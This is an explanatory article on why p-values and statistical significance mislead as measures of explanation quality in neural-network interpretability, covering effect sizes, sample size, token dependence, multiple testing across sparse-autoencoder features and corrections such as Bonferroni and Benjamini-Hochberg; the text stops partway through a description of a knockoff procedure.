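# Statistical significance as a misleading measure of explanation quality in AI interpretability

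## What a p-value measures and what an explanation claims

Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. Training sets the network's weights automatically, so nobody decides in advance what a given activation stands for. Researchers propose explanations afterwards, and much of the evidence for them is statistical. Papers often present this evidence with a p-value or the phrase "statistically significant".

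An explanation is correct if its specific claim about the network is true. Statistical significance measures how poorly the data fit the assumption that nothing interesting is going on. Correct explanations usually produce significant results, but many incorrect ones do too.

### The outputs of interpretability research

Four kinds of output come up repeatedly:

- A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. Researchers record activations for many inputs, label each input (for instance, by whether a sentence is in the past tense), train the probe on some of them and report its accuracy on the rest.
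- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Each item is a feature. A person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "medical text".
- A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a particular task. Researchers often test circuits by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring how the output changes.
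- An attribution map gives each part of a single input a score for its importance to the output. For an image, the map is usually a heatmap laid over the picture.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and confidence intervals

Researchers compare a result against a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing of interest is happening. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value falls below a threshold they chose before seeing the data, most often 0.05.

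Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *Not All Claims are Created Equal*, work through an example with two question-answering systems. One system answered 1,721 of 2,376 questions correctly (72.4%) and the other answered 1,637 (68.9%). The null hypothesis is that both have the same underlying accuracy, in which case the best estimate of that accuracy is the pooled figure, 70.7%. The test divides the observed gap by the amount of variation to expect from chance:

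z = (0.7243 − 0.6890) / √(0.7066 × 0.2934 × (1/2376 + 1/2376)) ≈ 2.68

If the systems were equally good, the first would come out ahead by this much or more with probability 0.0037. That is the p-value.

The effect size is how large a difference or association is, regardless of how certain we are that it isn't zero. Here it is 3.5 percentage points. A confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that the same kind of test would not reject. The usual 95% interval for these data runs from about 0.9 to 6.1 points. (The paper reports a narrower one, 1.4 to 5.7, because its formula uses the cut-off for a one-sided test.) So the p-value of 0.0037 is compatible with an advantage of less than one point, which few users would notice, or of six points. Interpretability papers often leave this range out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, notes that researchers usually summarise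 experiments such as ablations by a single estimate, which makes it hard to tell a stable effect from sampling noise.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so the result cannot also be the probability that it is true, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. One minus the p-value is therefore not the probability that an explanation is true. The p-value also does not measure the size of an effect, since a very small effect can be significant in a large study.

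Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value calculation assumes much more than the null hypothesis, a point textbooks often omit. For example, it assumes that the observations were sampled as the test requires and that nobody picked the analysis for publication because its p-value was small. A small p-value indicates that the data fit the whole set of assumptions badly, but it does not identify which assumption is wrong.

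### How researchers read p-values

Sadeqi Azer and colleagues also surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field from which many interpretability methods come. They invited about 450 randomly chosen authors from a major 2018 conference, and 55 replied. Of these, 86% said they were fairly to completely confident that they could interpret p-values.

One question described a classifier that improved from 38% to 45%, a result significant at the 0.01 level. This means that if the two classifiers were equally good, a gap this large would have a probability of at most 0.01. The most common answer was that the better classifier would have a 99% chance of winning again in a repeat of the experiment, which is a much stronger claim that the test does not support.

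Only about one in eight of those invited to take the survey did so. The answer key to another question also appears to be wrong. For a result with p above 0.05, it marks as correct the option that chance alone would produce such an improvement less than one time in 20. The paper's main finding, that only a small percentage answered a basic question correctly, therefore deserves some caution. But the misreading is well established. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found the same kinds of error in every group, including statisticians. They also found other surveys that had marked wrong answers as right. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) documents an AI data-analysis agent that also misread p-values, treating high values as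 a sign of high significance when low values are.

The word "significant" adds to the confusion. When the survey's respondents imagined reading in an abstract that one system "significantly improves" over another, about 82% expected a hypothesis test behind the claim and 57% expected a notable improvement. Almost all of the 439 papers at the 2018 conference used the word "significant", but only 73 used p-values and six gave confidence intervals.

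### Four claims an explanation can make

A reader who interprets a p-value correctly still has to match it to the right claim. The same label can stand for claims of very different strength about a network. The table lists four, from weakest to strongest, for an SAE feature labeled "medical text".

| Claim | What it means for the "medical text" feature | Evidence that bears on it directly |
|---|---|---|
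| Association | The feature is active more often on medical text than on other text | Activation counts on passages of known type |
| Decodability | The activations reveal whether a passage is medical | Accurate prediction on new passages |
| Use | The network's output on medical text depends on the feature | Ablation or another intervention |
| Unique mechanism | This feature, and no rival, produces the network's behaviour on medical text | Interventions that also exclude the rivals |

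Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 medical passages and 1,000 others, and finds the feature active on 300 of the medical passages and 200 of the others. If the feature had no association with medical text, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about once in four million tries, so the researcher can safely reject "no association". The effect size is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 to 14.

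Now suppose the researcher uses the feature to decide whether a passage is medical, and answers "yes" whenever it is active. This gives the right answer for 300 medical passages and 800 others, an accuracy of 55% where guessing would give 50%. Any association lets a predictor beat guessing by something, so the two claims shade into each other. But a claim of decodability is normally a claim that the prediction is good, and the tiny p-value gave no hint that it would be this poor. A probe trained on all the activations in the layer might do far better. That would show that the layer carries the information, while leaving open what this one feature contributes. (Whether a high probe accuracy is itself good evidence is a separate dispute, over control tasks.)

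The counts are also consistent with other labels. The feature might be active on technical words with Latin roots, which are common in medicine but also appear in law and botany. Its association with medical text would then be real, but the label would still be an incorrect description of what activates it.

A network can carry information that its later layers ignore, so showing that it uses a feature requires a further experiment. The researcher could ablate the feature and compare the network's predictions on medical passages before and after. If nothing changes, the network does not depend on the feature for those passages, even though the p-value is still one in four million. If the predictions get worse, the researcher has evidence that the network uses the feature, at least on the passages tested. This experiment has its own null hypothesis, that removing the feature makes no difference,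 and needs its own test.

A successful ablation would still not show that the feature is the mechanism. Other features might do the same job, or the ablation might disturb several things at once. Each rival explanation needs its own comparison, so there is no single null hypothesis to reject. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), an overview of open problems for statisticians, interpretability researchers also have no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

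Rejecting "no association" is therefore direct evidence only of an association. It has some indirect value for the other claims as a fairly lenient screening test, because a feature with no relation to medical text would be a poor candidate for the network's medical mechanism.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder", which separates questions about what goes together, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. In the paper's example, if activations in one layer of a chatbot predict whether it refuses harmful requests, a researcher may conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing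 the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher has found an effect under the tested conditions, but other routes to refusal may exist.

A pilot study by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. Typically, a paper would report a probing result with the verb "encodes". The figure is rough because language models labelled the claims, and they agreed less than the researchers had required in advance on how strongly each claim was worded. When the main labelling model repeated the task through an automated pipeline, the share of claims it flagged fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. The researchers also warn against citing the result as proof that the underlying findings are unreliable, since the study measured wording and many of the findings may well be right.

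### Explanations without an agreed meaning

The "medical text" label has a meaning that people can check, but it is unclear what some other explanations mean. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, point out that an explanation method reduces the trained model, a very complicated function, to a few numbers, much as an average reduces a dataset to one number. In that sense, an explanation is a statistic. By their definition, a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalises an intuitive concept and its relationship to that concept is clear.

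A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would alter the model's output, which answers a question anyone can understand. Bordt and colleagues argue that attribution maps do not answer such a clear question. The maps are all meant to show which parts of the input were important, but different methods give very different maps for the same prediction, so they cannot all be formalising the same concept. They contrast this with computability, where several independent definitions turned out to be equivalent, which gave mathematicians good reason to think they had captured the idea.

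The maps could disagree without all being meaningless, because "important" could cover several distinct concepts and one method might capture one of them well. But someone has to specify which concept, and Bordt and colleagues find that researchers who introduce new methods rarely do. They extend the argument to probes and SAEs, but accept that some probes, such as those that predict an outcome people already understand, answer a clear question. The main opposing view they discuss is that a model's explanations should work like the reasons people give for their own behaviour, and so support trust or general understanding. They think the resemblance between such explanations and human reasons is superficial.

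A researcher can compute a p-value for any statistic, including one with no agreed interpretation. Even if the p-value is valid, there may be no definite claim about the network for it to support.

### Significance as a quality metric

Researchers nonetheless use significance to grade explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations and sorts the proposals into 41 groups of metrics. One group, the "Significance Check", tests whether an explanation differs meaningfully from a random or naive baseline. For attribution maps, the baseline may be a random map. For concept-based explanations, researchers compare the relevance or activation of the extracted concepts with that of randomly sampled ones. In one variant, researchers train a classifier to tell real explanations from random ones and take high accuracy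 as a good sign.

The review lists only 15 references for this metric, compared with 119 for evaluating explanations on datasets where the right answer is known and 75 for changing the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and observing the output. These counts cover original proposals, so they do not show how often researchers use each metric.

Dembinsky and colleagues file the Significance Check under fidelity, the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's true reasoning. An explanation that looked no different from noise would fail that requirement, but one that differs from noise can still fail it. A map that traced the outline of the main object in every photograph would differ from random noise with a very small p-value, even if the network had based its decision on the background. The p-value depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and *The Dead Salmons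 of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more demanding one, in which the same method has to explain randomised computation.

A small p-value can accompany a true claim about a network, a weaker claim than the label suggests, or no clear claim at all. Probe accuracies and automated scores have the same problem. To judge how much weight such a result deserves, a reader needs to know what affects these numbers besides the correctness of the explanation.

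## Why p-values shrink as the sample grows

A p-value depends on both the strength of the effect and the amount of data. If two quantities are related, even weakly, a researcher can make the p-value as small as they like by collecting enough data.

### The arithmetic of a weak correlation

Suppose a researcher records how active a feature is on each token of a text (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and correlates this with some property of the token. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship. Even if the true correlation is zero, the r from a sample of n independent tokens will miss zero by chance, typically by about 1/√n. Dividing the observed r by this typical error gives the test statistic:

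z ≈ r ÷ (1/√n) = r√n

The approximation is good when r is small and n is large. The share of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for is r², so if r = 0.01, that share is 0.01%.

| Independent tokens | z | p-value (two-sided) | 95% confidence interval for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.32 | −0.010 to 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0016 | 0.004 to 0.016 |
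| 1,000,000 | 10 | about 10⁻²³ | 0.008 to 0.012 |
| 10,000,000 | 32 | about 10⁻²¹⁹ | 0.009 to 0.011 |

The relationship is equally feeble in every row.

Shalizi (2015), in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative*, shows that for n observations with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the test statistic grows as √n × μ/σ, and the p-value shrinks exponentially, at a rate of μ²/2σ² per observation. For a correlation of 0.01, the p-value falls roughly tenfold with every 46,000 extra tokens. Much the same happens with differences between groups and with regression coefficients. A p-value therefore mixes the size of an effect, the precision of the measurements and the sample size. Shalizi suggests that "statistically detectable" would have been a better term than "statistically significant".

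### Why an exact null is rarely true

This matters most in fields like interpretability, where data are plentiful and the null hypothesis is almost never exactly true. A psychologist has to recruit every participant, but a language model produces new activations for every token it reads, so researchers can collect a million observations with little effort.

In a classic argument about the null hypothesis, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1990) held that in the social sciences everything correlates with everything else to some extent, which he called the "crud factor". Any human trait has many causes, and those causes are correlated with one another, so it would take an extraordinary coincidence for two traits to have a correlation of exactly zero. In one example, Meehl and his colleague David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 variables, such as birth order, religion and liking for school, from a 1966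 survey of 57,000 high school students in Minnesota. All 105 pairs had a statistically significant relationship. Meehl stressed that the relationships were real, but many had no obvious explanation and others had several.

Larger samples make it easier for a worthless theory to pass a test. Suppose psychologists pick a theory and two variables at random, then pretend that the theory predicts a positive correlation between the variables. If the typical correlation in the field is 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, about 64% of the studies will detect a difference. Half of those differences will be in the "predicted" direction, so the theory has about a one in three chance of success, where most readers would expect one in 20. With unlimited data, nearly every study would detect a difference, and the chance of success would rise to one in two.

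Activations in a neural network also have interrelated causes. Those in the same layer all depend on the same token and the text before it, and properties of text are correlated with each other. Medical writing, for example, has longer words, more numbers and more formal grammar than casual conversation, so a feature that responds to any of these will correlate with "medical text".

Meehl applied the argument only to correlational research and exempted pure experiments, though Lykken thought this too cautious. Probing and feature labelling are correlational. Ablation is an experiment, but an effect of exactly zero is implausible there too, because removing an active component will usually change the output at least slightly.

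Meehl argued that these background correlations can be large enough to mislead even readers who look at their size, since scales of a standard personality test typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40 with each other. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* gives some support, because even the non-significant correlations in its sample were larger on average than they would be if the true values were all zero. Some of them may have been real effects that the studies were too small to detect. None of these figures carries over to neural networks, but a researcher can estimate the background level for a given network by correlating a feature with many properties that nobody thinks it represents.

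### Warnings from statisticians

Information systems researchers encountered this problem when they began using the internet to collect samples of well over 10,000 observations. Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013), in *Too Big to Fail*, surveyed large-sample papers in the field and found that many supported their hypotheses with only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient. This evidence establishes that an effect exists and its direction, but not whether it is large enough to matter.

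In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), its first statement on a specific matter of statistical practice. The fifth principle in the statement is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result. Even a large effect can produce an unimpressive p-value if the sample is small or the measurements are poor. Wasserstein and Lazar said that nothing in the statement was new and that statisticians had been giving these warnings for decades, "to little avail".

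Stark (2016) objected to the emphasis on effects because many hypothesis tests involve no "effect" whose size anyone could estimate. A p-value can help to assess whether a given explanation of the data is adequate, and science progresses partly by ruling explanations out. This is a fair defence, and it suits an interpretability researcher whose explanation makes exact predictions, because the explanation becomes the null hypothesis and a small p-value counts against it. But with enough data, even an explanation that is very nearly right will fail the test, so the researcher has to look at how badly it fails.

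### Small p-values in interpretability papers

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small language model on facts about one set of made-up names and then on facts about another. Probes could tell from the model's activations which set a name came from. To check whether the probes were only detecting that one set produced larger activations overall, the researchers compared the average magnitudes for the two sets. At one token position, these were 19.23 and 19.27, a gap of 0.2%, with a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻¹³.

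The effect size is more informative. Cohen's d is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and here it was 0.16. If the magnitudes in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, someone who guessed the set from magnitude alone would be right about 53% of the time. At another position, the p-value was 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁶⁴ and d was 0.64, so such guesses would be right about 63% of the time. At a third position, the magnitudes did not differ detectably (p = 0.93), yet a probe was right about 70% of the time. The p-values were therefore a poor guide to whether magnitude explained the probes' success. Krasheninnikov and colleagues got better evidence by matching the two sets on magnitude and five other statistics and retraining the probes. At most positions, this reduced accuracy no more than randomly discarding the same amount of data did.

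Tiny p-values are also useless for ranking results. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) compares activations for items that take part in "clustering" (a run of related items) and "switching" (a move to a new group). For one model, Gemma-9B, all 17 layers listed have significant differences, with p-values from about 10⁻¹³ down to 10⁻⁶⁸. The coefficients vary fivefold, from −0.155 to −0.795, and the order of the p-values does not always match. Layer 24 has a larger coefficient than layer 8 (−0.354 against −0.259) but a p-value about 10¹⁵ times as large. (Comparing coefficients in this way assumes that activations in different layers are on similar scales.)

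The number of standard deviations is no better a measure than the p-value. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features that tend to be active in the same documents and tested whether the features in each group also point in similar directions. For the same groups, one test rejected the null hypothesis at 954 standard deviations and another at 74. These figures are good evidence that the pattern is not a fluke, but they don't measure how closely grouping by activity matches grouping by direction, which Li and colleagues measured separately.

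Some researchers have recognised the problem in their own results. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) tests whether attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, shift their attention towards a particular passage. Of 96 heads, 94 passed even after correction for multiple tests, so the paper calls the correction uninformative and turns to effect sizes. It reports that the median shift in the layer of interest was 1.9 times the median in three control layers. Comparing the largest shifts instead gave a ratio of 1.16, and comparing the layer's largest shift with the controls' median gave 4.5. Effect sizes therefore also depend on researchers' choices, but readers can see what was compared.

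### Tokens are not independent

The formula z ≈ r√n also assumes that each token is independent evidence. Tokens from the same document share a topic, author and style, so the thousandth token adds much less information than the first.

To see how much less, it helps to treat the correlation as an average. Rescale both variables to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and multiply them together for each token. The average of these products is r. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the products are within a document: it is the share of their variance that lies between documents. For documents of m tokens each, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tokens by a factor called the design effect:

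design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If a million tokens come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with a within-document correlation of ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. The effective sample size is then 1,000,000 / 50.95, or about 19,600. For a correlation of r = 0.01, z falls from 10 to about 1.4, and the p-value rises from 10⁻²³ to 0.16. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the confidence interval widens by the square root of the design effect, which is about seven here.

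ρ can easily reach 0.05. If the feature and the property are unrelated, the ρ of their products is roughly the feature's intraclass correlation multiplied by the property's, so an intraclass correlation of 0.22 for each would be enough. Longer documents would barely increase the effective sample size, because with 1,000 documents it can never exceed 1,000 ÷ 0.05 = 20,000. Spreading the same million tokens over 10,000 documents of 100 tokens would raise it to about 168,000 if ρ stayed the same.

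*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, uses 2,400 responses, 20 for each prompt. The intraclass correlation is 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9, so the responses carry about as much information as 407 independent ones.

Researchers can also use clustered standard errors to correct for the problem. The formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster. It counts each cluster as one observation if the observations within it are identical, and gives the ordinary standard error if they are unrelated. The method needs enough clusters, and *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With only 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time.

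Clustering the standard errors can change which findings remain significant. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry in language models, reanalysed its data this way. The large effects remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not. The effect estimates stayed the same.

Clustering can also make a comparison more precise. If a researcher runs a network with and without a component on the same prompts, the differences between prompts cancel out. Even after correcting for clustering, a large enough sample will make a tiny correlation statistically significant. With about 51,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, z would be back to 10, and the correlation would still be 0.01.

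### What large samples are good for

*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* argues that testing for an effect of exactly zero leads to worse inferences in large datasets than in small ones. That is true for a reader who checks only whether the result is significant, but more data helps a reader who looks at the confidence interval. In the table above, the correlation could be negative, zero or 0.03 with 10,000 tokens, while a million independent tokens are enough to show that it is about 0.01.

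Precision does not remove systematic errors, though. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, a review of research on video games and youth aggression, endorses large samples but warns that flaws in data collection can produce small, misleading correlations. In interpretability, a few mislabelled tokens might do the same.

Small effects can also matter, particularly when the property is rare. Suppose a property occurs on one token in 10,000, and a feature is active on 11% of those tokens and 1% of others. The feature is eleven times as likely to be active when the property is present, yet the correlation is only about 0.01. Even if the feature were active on every token with the property, the correlation would be about 0.1. A researcher who dismissed every correlation below 0.1 would miss most features of this kind.

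Small samples can hide real effects. If the researcher had tested the "medical text" feature on 50 passages of each kind instead of 1,000, the same percentages would have given a p-value of 0.25. Meehl complained about this too, and compared running a study with a 60% chance of detecting a real effect to using a batch of litmus papers in which 40% are duds.

One remedy is to test against the smallest effect that would matter instead of zero. Sadeqi Azer and colleagues recommend deciding in advance whether to claim that one system is better or that it is better by some margin. In their comparison of two question-answering systems, changing the null hypothesis from "no advantage" to "an advantage of at most one percentage point" would raise the p-value from 0.0037 to about 0.03. They also describe a Bayesian version, which uses a "region of practical equivalence", a range around zero where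 differences are too small to matter.

The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the effect is at least as large as the chosen margin, in either direction, so rejecting it is evidence that the effect is negligible. At the 5% level, the researcher can reject it if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If the margin for r is ±0.05, the correlation in the million clustered tokens counts as negligible, because its interval is −0.002 to 0.022. A sample of 1,000 independent tokens with the same r gives an interval of −0.042 to 0.062, which extends beyond the margin, so the result is inconclusive. Neither correlation would be significant in an ordinary test.

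Choosing the margin takes judgement, and critics can fairly call any choice arbitrary. But testing against zero also sets a margin, and few people would defend zero as the smallest effect worth knowing about. A margin of 0.05 would be a bad choice for the rare property above, because an elevenfold difference would fall below it. Meehl suggested taking the margin from the theory. If a theorist expects a correlation of at least 0.35, a smaller one should count against the theory, even if it is statistically significant.

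## Searching thousands of features for the best match

An SAE dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, and a researcher looking for one that represents sentiment will usually compare all of them with the sentiment labels and report the best matches. In a search that large, some features will match by luck. An ordinary p-value describes a single test chosen in advance, so it doesn't account for how many others the researcher ran.

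### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists ran into this problem earlier. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Researchers test whether each voxel's signal changes while the subject performs a task.

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, and several formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

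Chance alone should produce about eight such voxels. They tend to cluster because standard processing smooths the image and makes neighbouring voxels alike. When the researchers corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was significant, even at a lenient threshold of 0.25.

Bennett and colleagues' full paper also reported how often other researchers made such a correction. In 2008, 74% of the relevant articles in NeuroImage did, compared with only 9 of 42 presenters at one conference poster session. Many of the others used a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, an approach that doesn't adapt to the number of voxels tested. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize and, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, changed how researchers think about corrections in fMRI.

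*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the network and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then found each layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, and correlated every component with whether the review was positive. With 300 sentences, a correlation of about 0.11 in either direction is enough for p < 0.05. Some components passed this threshold even though the network was untrained.

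The researchers deliberately left out the correction, which they note would remove this result. They call this the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is too large to be a sampling fluke but no larger than what the same method finds in a random network, so ruling it out requires a different null hypothesis.

### How good a match luck can produce

Suppose a researcher tests each of an SAE's 73,728 features for correlation with sentiment across 1,000 independent sentences, and none of the features has any true association with sentiment. Each test has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05, so on average about 3,700 features (73,728 × 0.05) will be false positives. This average is the same even if the features are related to one another, but the count will vary more from one dataset to the next because related features tend to reach significance together.

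The strongest correlation will also look respectable. For a single feature, the chance that z = r√n exceeds some value u in either direction is roughly 2e^(−u²/2), ignoring a factor that changes slowly. Among m features, the expected number that exceed u is m times this. Setting that number to one and solving for u gives the approximate size of the largest correlation:

largest |r| ≈ √(2 ln(2m) / n) = √(2 × ln(147,456) / 1,000) ≈ 0.15

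The omitted factor makes this figure slightly too high. For independent features, a more exact calculation gives about 0.14. A reader who saw only that feature would calculate a p-value of about one in 100,000.

Increasing the data to 10,000 sentences would lower the best correlation to about 0.044, but about 3,700 features would still pass the significance test. Dictionary size has little effect on the best correlation. With the original number of sentences and only 1,000 features, it would typically still be about 0.11.

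These calculations assume that each feature is active often enough for r to follow a bell curve, but many SAE features are active on very few sentences. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 sentences mention a rare concept, and a feature is active on just one sentence. If that sentence happens to be one of the ten, the correlation is 0.31 and the formula gives a p-value of about 10⁻²³. The true probability of this coincidence is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the dictionary has 2,000 features like this, about 20 of them will appear highly significant by chance. Correcting for multiple tests will not remove them, because the p-values being corrected are wrong. An exact test, which counts the possible arrangements, gives the correct p-value of 0.01.

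Ratios have a related weakness. One way to score a feature is to divide a token's frequency where the feature is active by its frequency overall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) points out that if a feature is active on every occurrence of a rare token, this ratio equals the total number of tokens divided by the number of times the feature was active. The number of occurrences cancels out, so a feature active only once, by accident, can get the highest possible score. Some researchers therefore require a minimum level of activity. For example, *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) considers only those of its 16,384 features that are active in at least 5% of the protein sequences of interest. Such a rule also excludes features for rare concepts.

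### Picking and scoring on the same data

Selection also makes real associations look stronger than they are. Suppose that 1,000 of the 73,728 features have a true correlation of 0.10 with sentiment and the rest have none. The researcher reports only features with a measured correlation above 0.16, which is strict enough that a false positive is unlikely. About 28 of the 1,000 will pass, because random error happened to raise their measured correlations. Those correlations will average about 0.17, which is about 70% too high.

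*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse the selection. Double dipping distorts estimates and invalidates tests unless the result is independent of the selection rule. In a simulation described by MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, two conditions had the same true effect but differed significantly (p < 0.01) in a region chosen using the same data. The difference disappeared when independent data defined the region. Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one instance of double dipping in 57 of 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals, as Begley reported in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*.

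*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) describes the best-known example. Many studies had reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and traits such as proneness to anxiety. Personality tests and fMRI scans are not reliable enough to make such high correlations likely. If repeated personality tests correlate at 0.8 and repeated scans at 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between the two is √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75, even if the underlying relationship is perfect.

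Vul and colleagues asked the researchers how they had calculated the figures. In 28 of the 53 papers for which they got answers, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the trait and then reported the correlation for those voxels in the same data. To show the effect of this selection, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. They averaged the voxels that correlated positively with a simulated trait at p < 0.01, which for 10 subjects means a correlation of at least about 0.7. The average correlated with the trait even more strongly than a typical selected voxel did, because averaging cancels the noise that differs between the voxels and keeps what they have in common.

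Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, thought the argument was overstated. They said that its valid points were already familiar to the field, and that the call for researchers to restate or retract results cast unfair suspicion on sound methods of inference. They have a point about significance, because researchers who correct properly for the number of voxels can still conclude that some association exists, as Vul and colleagues accept in principle. That conclusion does not extend to the size of the correlation, which readers of these papers had little reason to doubt.

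A researcher can correct the estimate with a held-out split, picking a feature using one part of the data and measuring it on the rest. In the dictionary with no true associations, the best feature in 500 sentences would have a correlation of about 0.20. In the other 500, its expected correlation is zero, with a typical error of 0.045, because chance patterns in the first half don't affect the second. If its true correlation were 0.10, its correlation in the second half would average 0.10. The usual significance threshold of 0.05 is valid there because the researcher tests only one feature.

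Splitting the data leaves less for each step, so the researcher is more likely to pick the wrong feature and will measure the chosen one less precisely. Splitting also works only if the two parts are independent. Sentences from one document should all go in the same part, and a researcher who dislikes the held-out result and goes back for another feature has used the held-out data for selection. Interpretability researchers use such splits. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* divides 1,200 text sequences three ways, for training the SAE, scoring features and testing the chosen ones. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) selects features on 7,063 prompts and evaluates them on 1,755 others.

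### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who wants a list of features, not just one, has to decide how strict the significance threshold should be. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 73,728 features and an overall level of 0.05, each feature needs a p-value below 0.05 / 73,728, or about 6.8 × 10⁻⁷. The probability of at least one false positive, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the individual probabilities, which is 0.05. This holds however the features are related.

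Holm's version gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

For exploratory work, a few false positives may be a fair price for finding more real associations. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among all findings:

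1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × α / m, where α is the target FDR.
3. Declare the features with the k smallest p-values significant.

If the cut-off is t, at most m × t false positives will pass on average. If k features pass, the estimated share of false ones is m × t / k, and the procedure uses the most lenient cut-off that keeps this share at or below α. If 1,000 features pass at an FDR of 5%, the cut-off is about 0.00068. That would let through about 50 false positives if almost all the features had no association.

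| Rule for 73,728 features and 1,000 sentences | p-value needed | Smallest \|r\| that passes | Expected false positives if no feature has an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 0.062 | 3,686 |
| The salmon study's uncorrected threshold | 0.001 | 0.104 | 74 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, if 1,000 features pass | 0.00068 | 0.107 | 50 |
| Bonferroni | 0.00000068 | 0.157 | 0.05 |

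If there were no associations, Benjamini-Hochberg would almost never choose the cut-off in the third row, because fewer than 1,000 features would pass it. The procedure would usually report no features.

The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Tests on SAE features may not meet this requirement, since some features suppress or replace others. Another version of the procedure allows any kind of dependence, but it makes the cut-offs about 12 times as strict for a dictionary of this size.

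### Knockoffs

If several features are active on the same sentences and one of them tracks sentiment, the others will correlate with sentiment too, and testing each feature separately will select them all. Model-X knockoffs address this by testing whether a feature helps to predict the label once all the other features are known.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. The procedure was as follows:

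1. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
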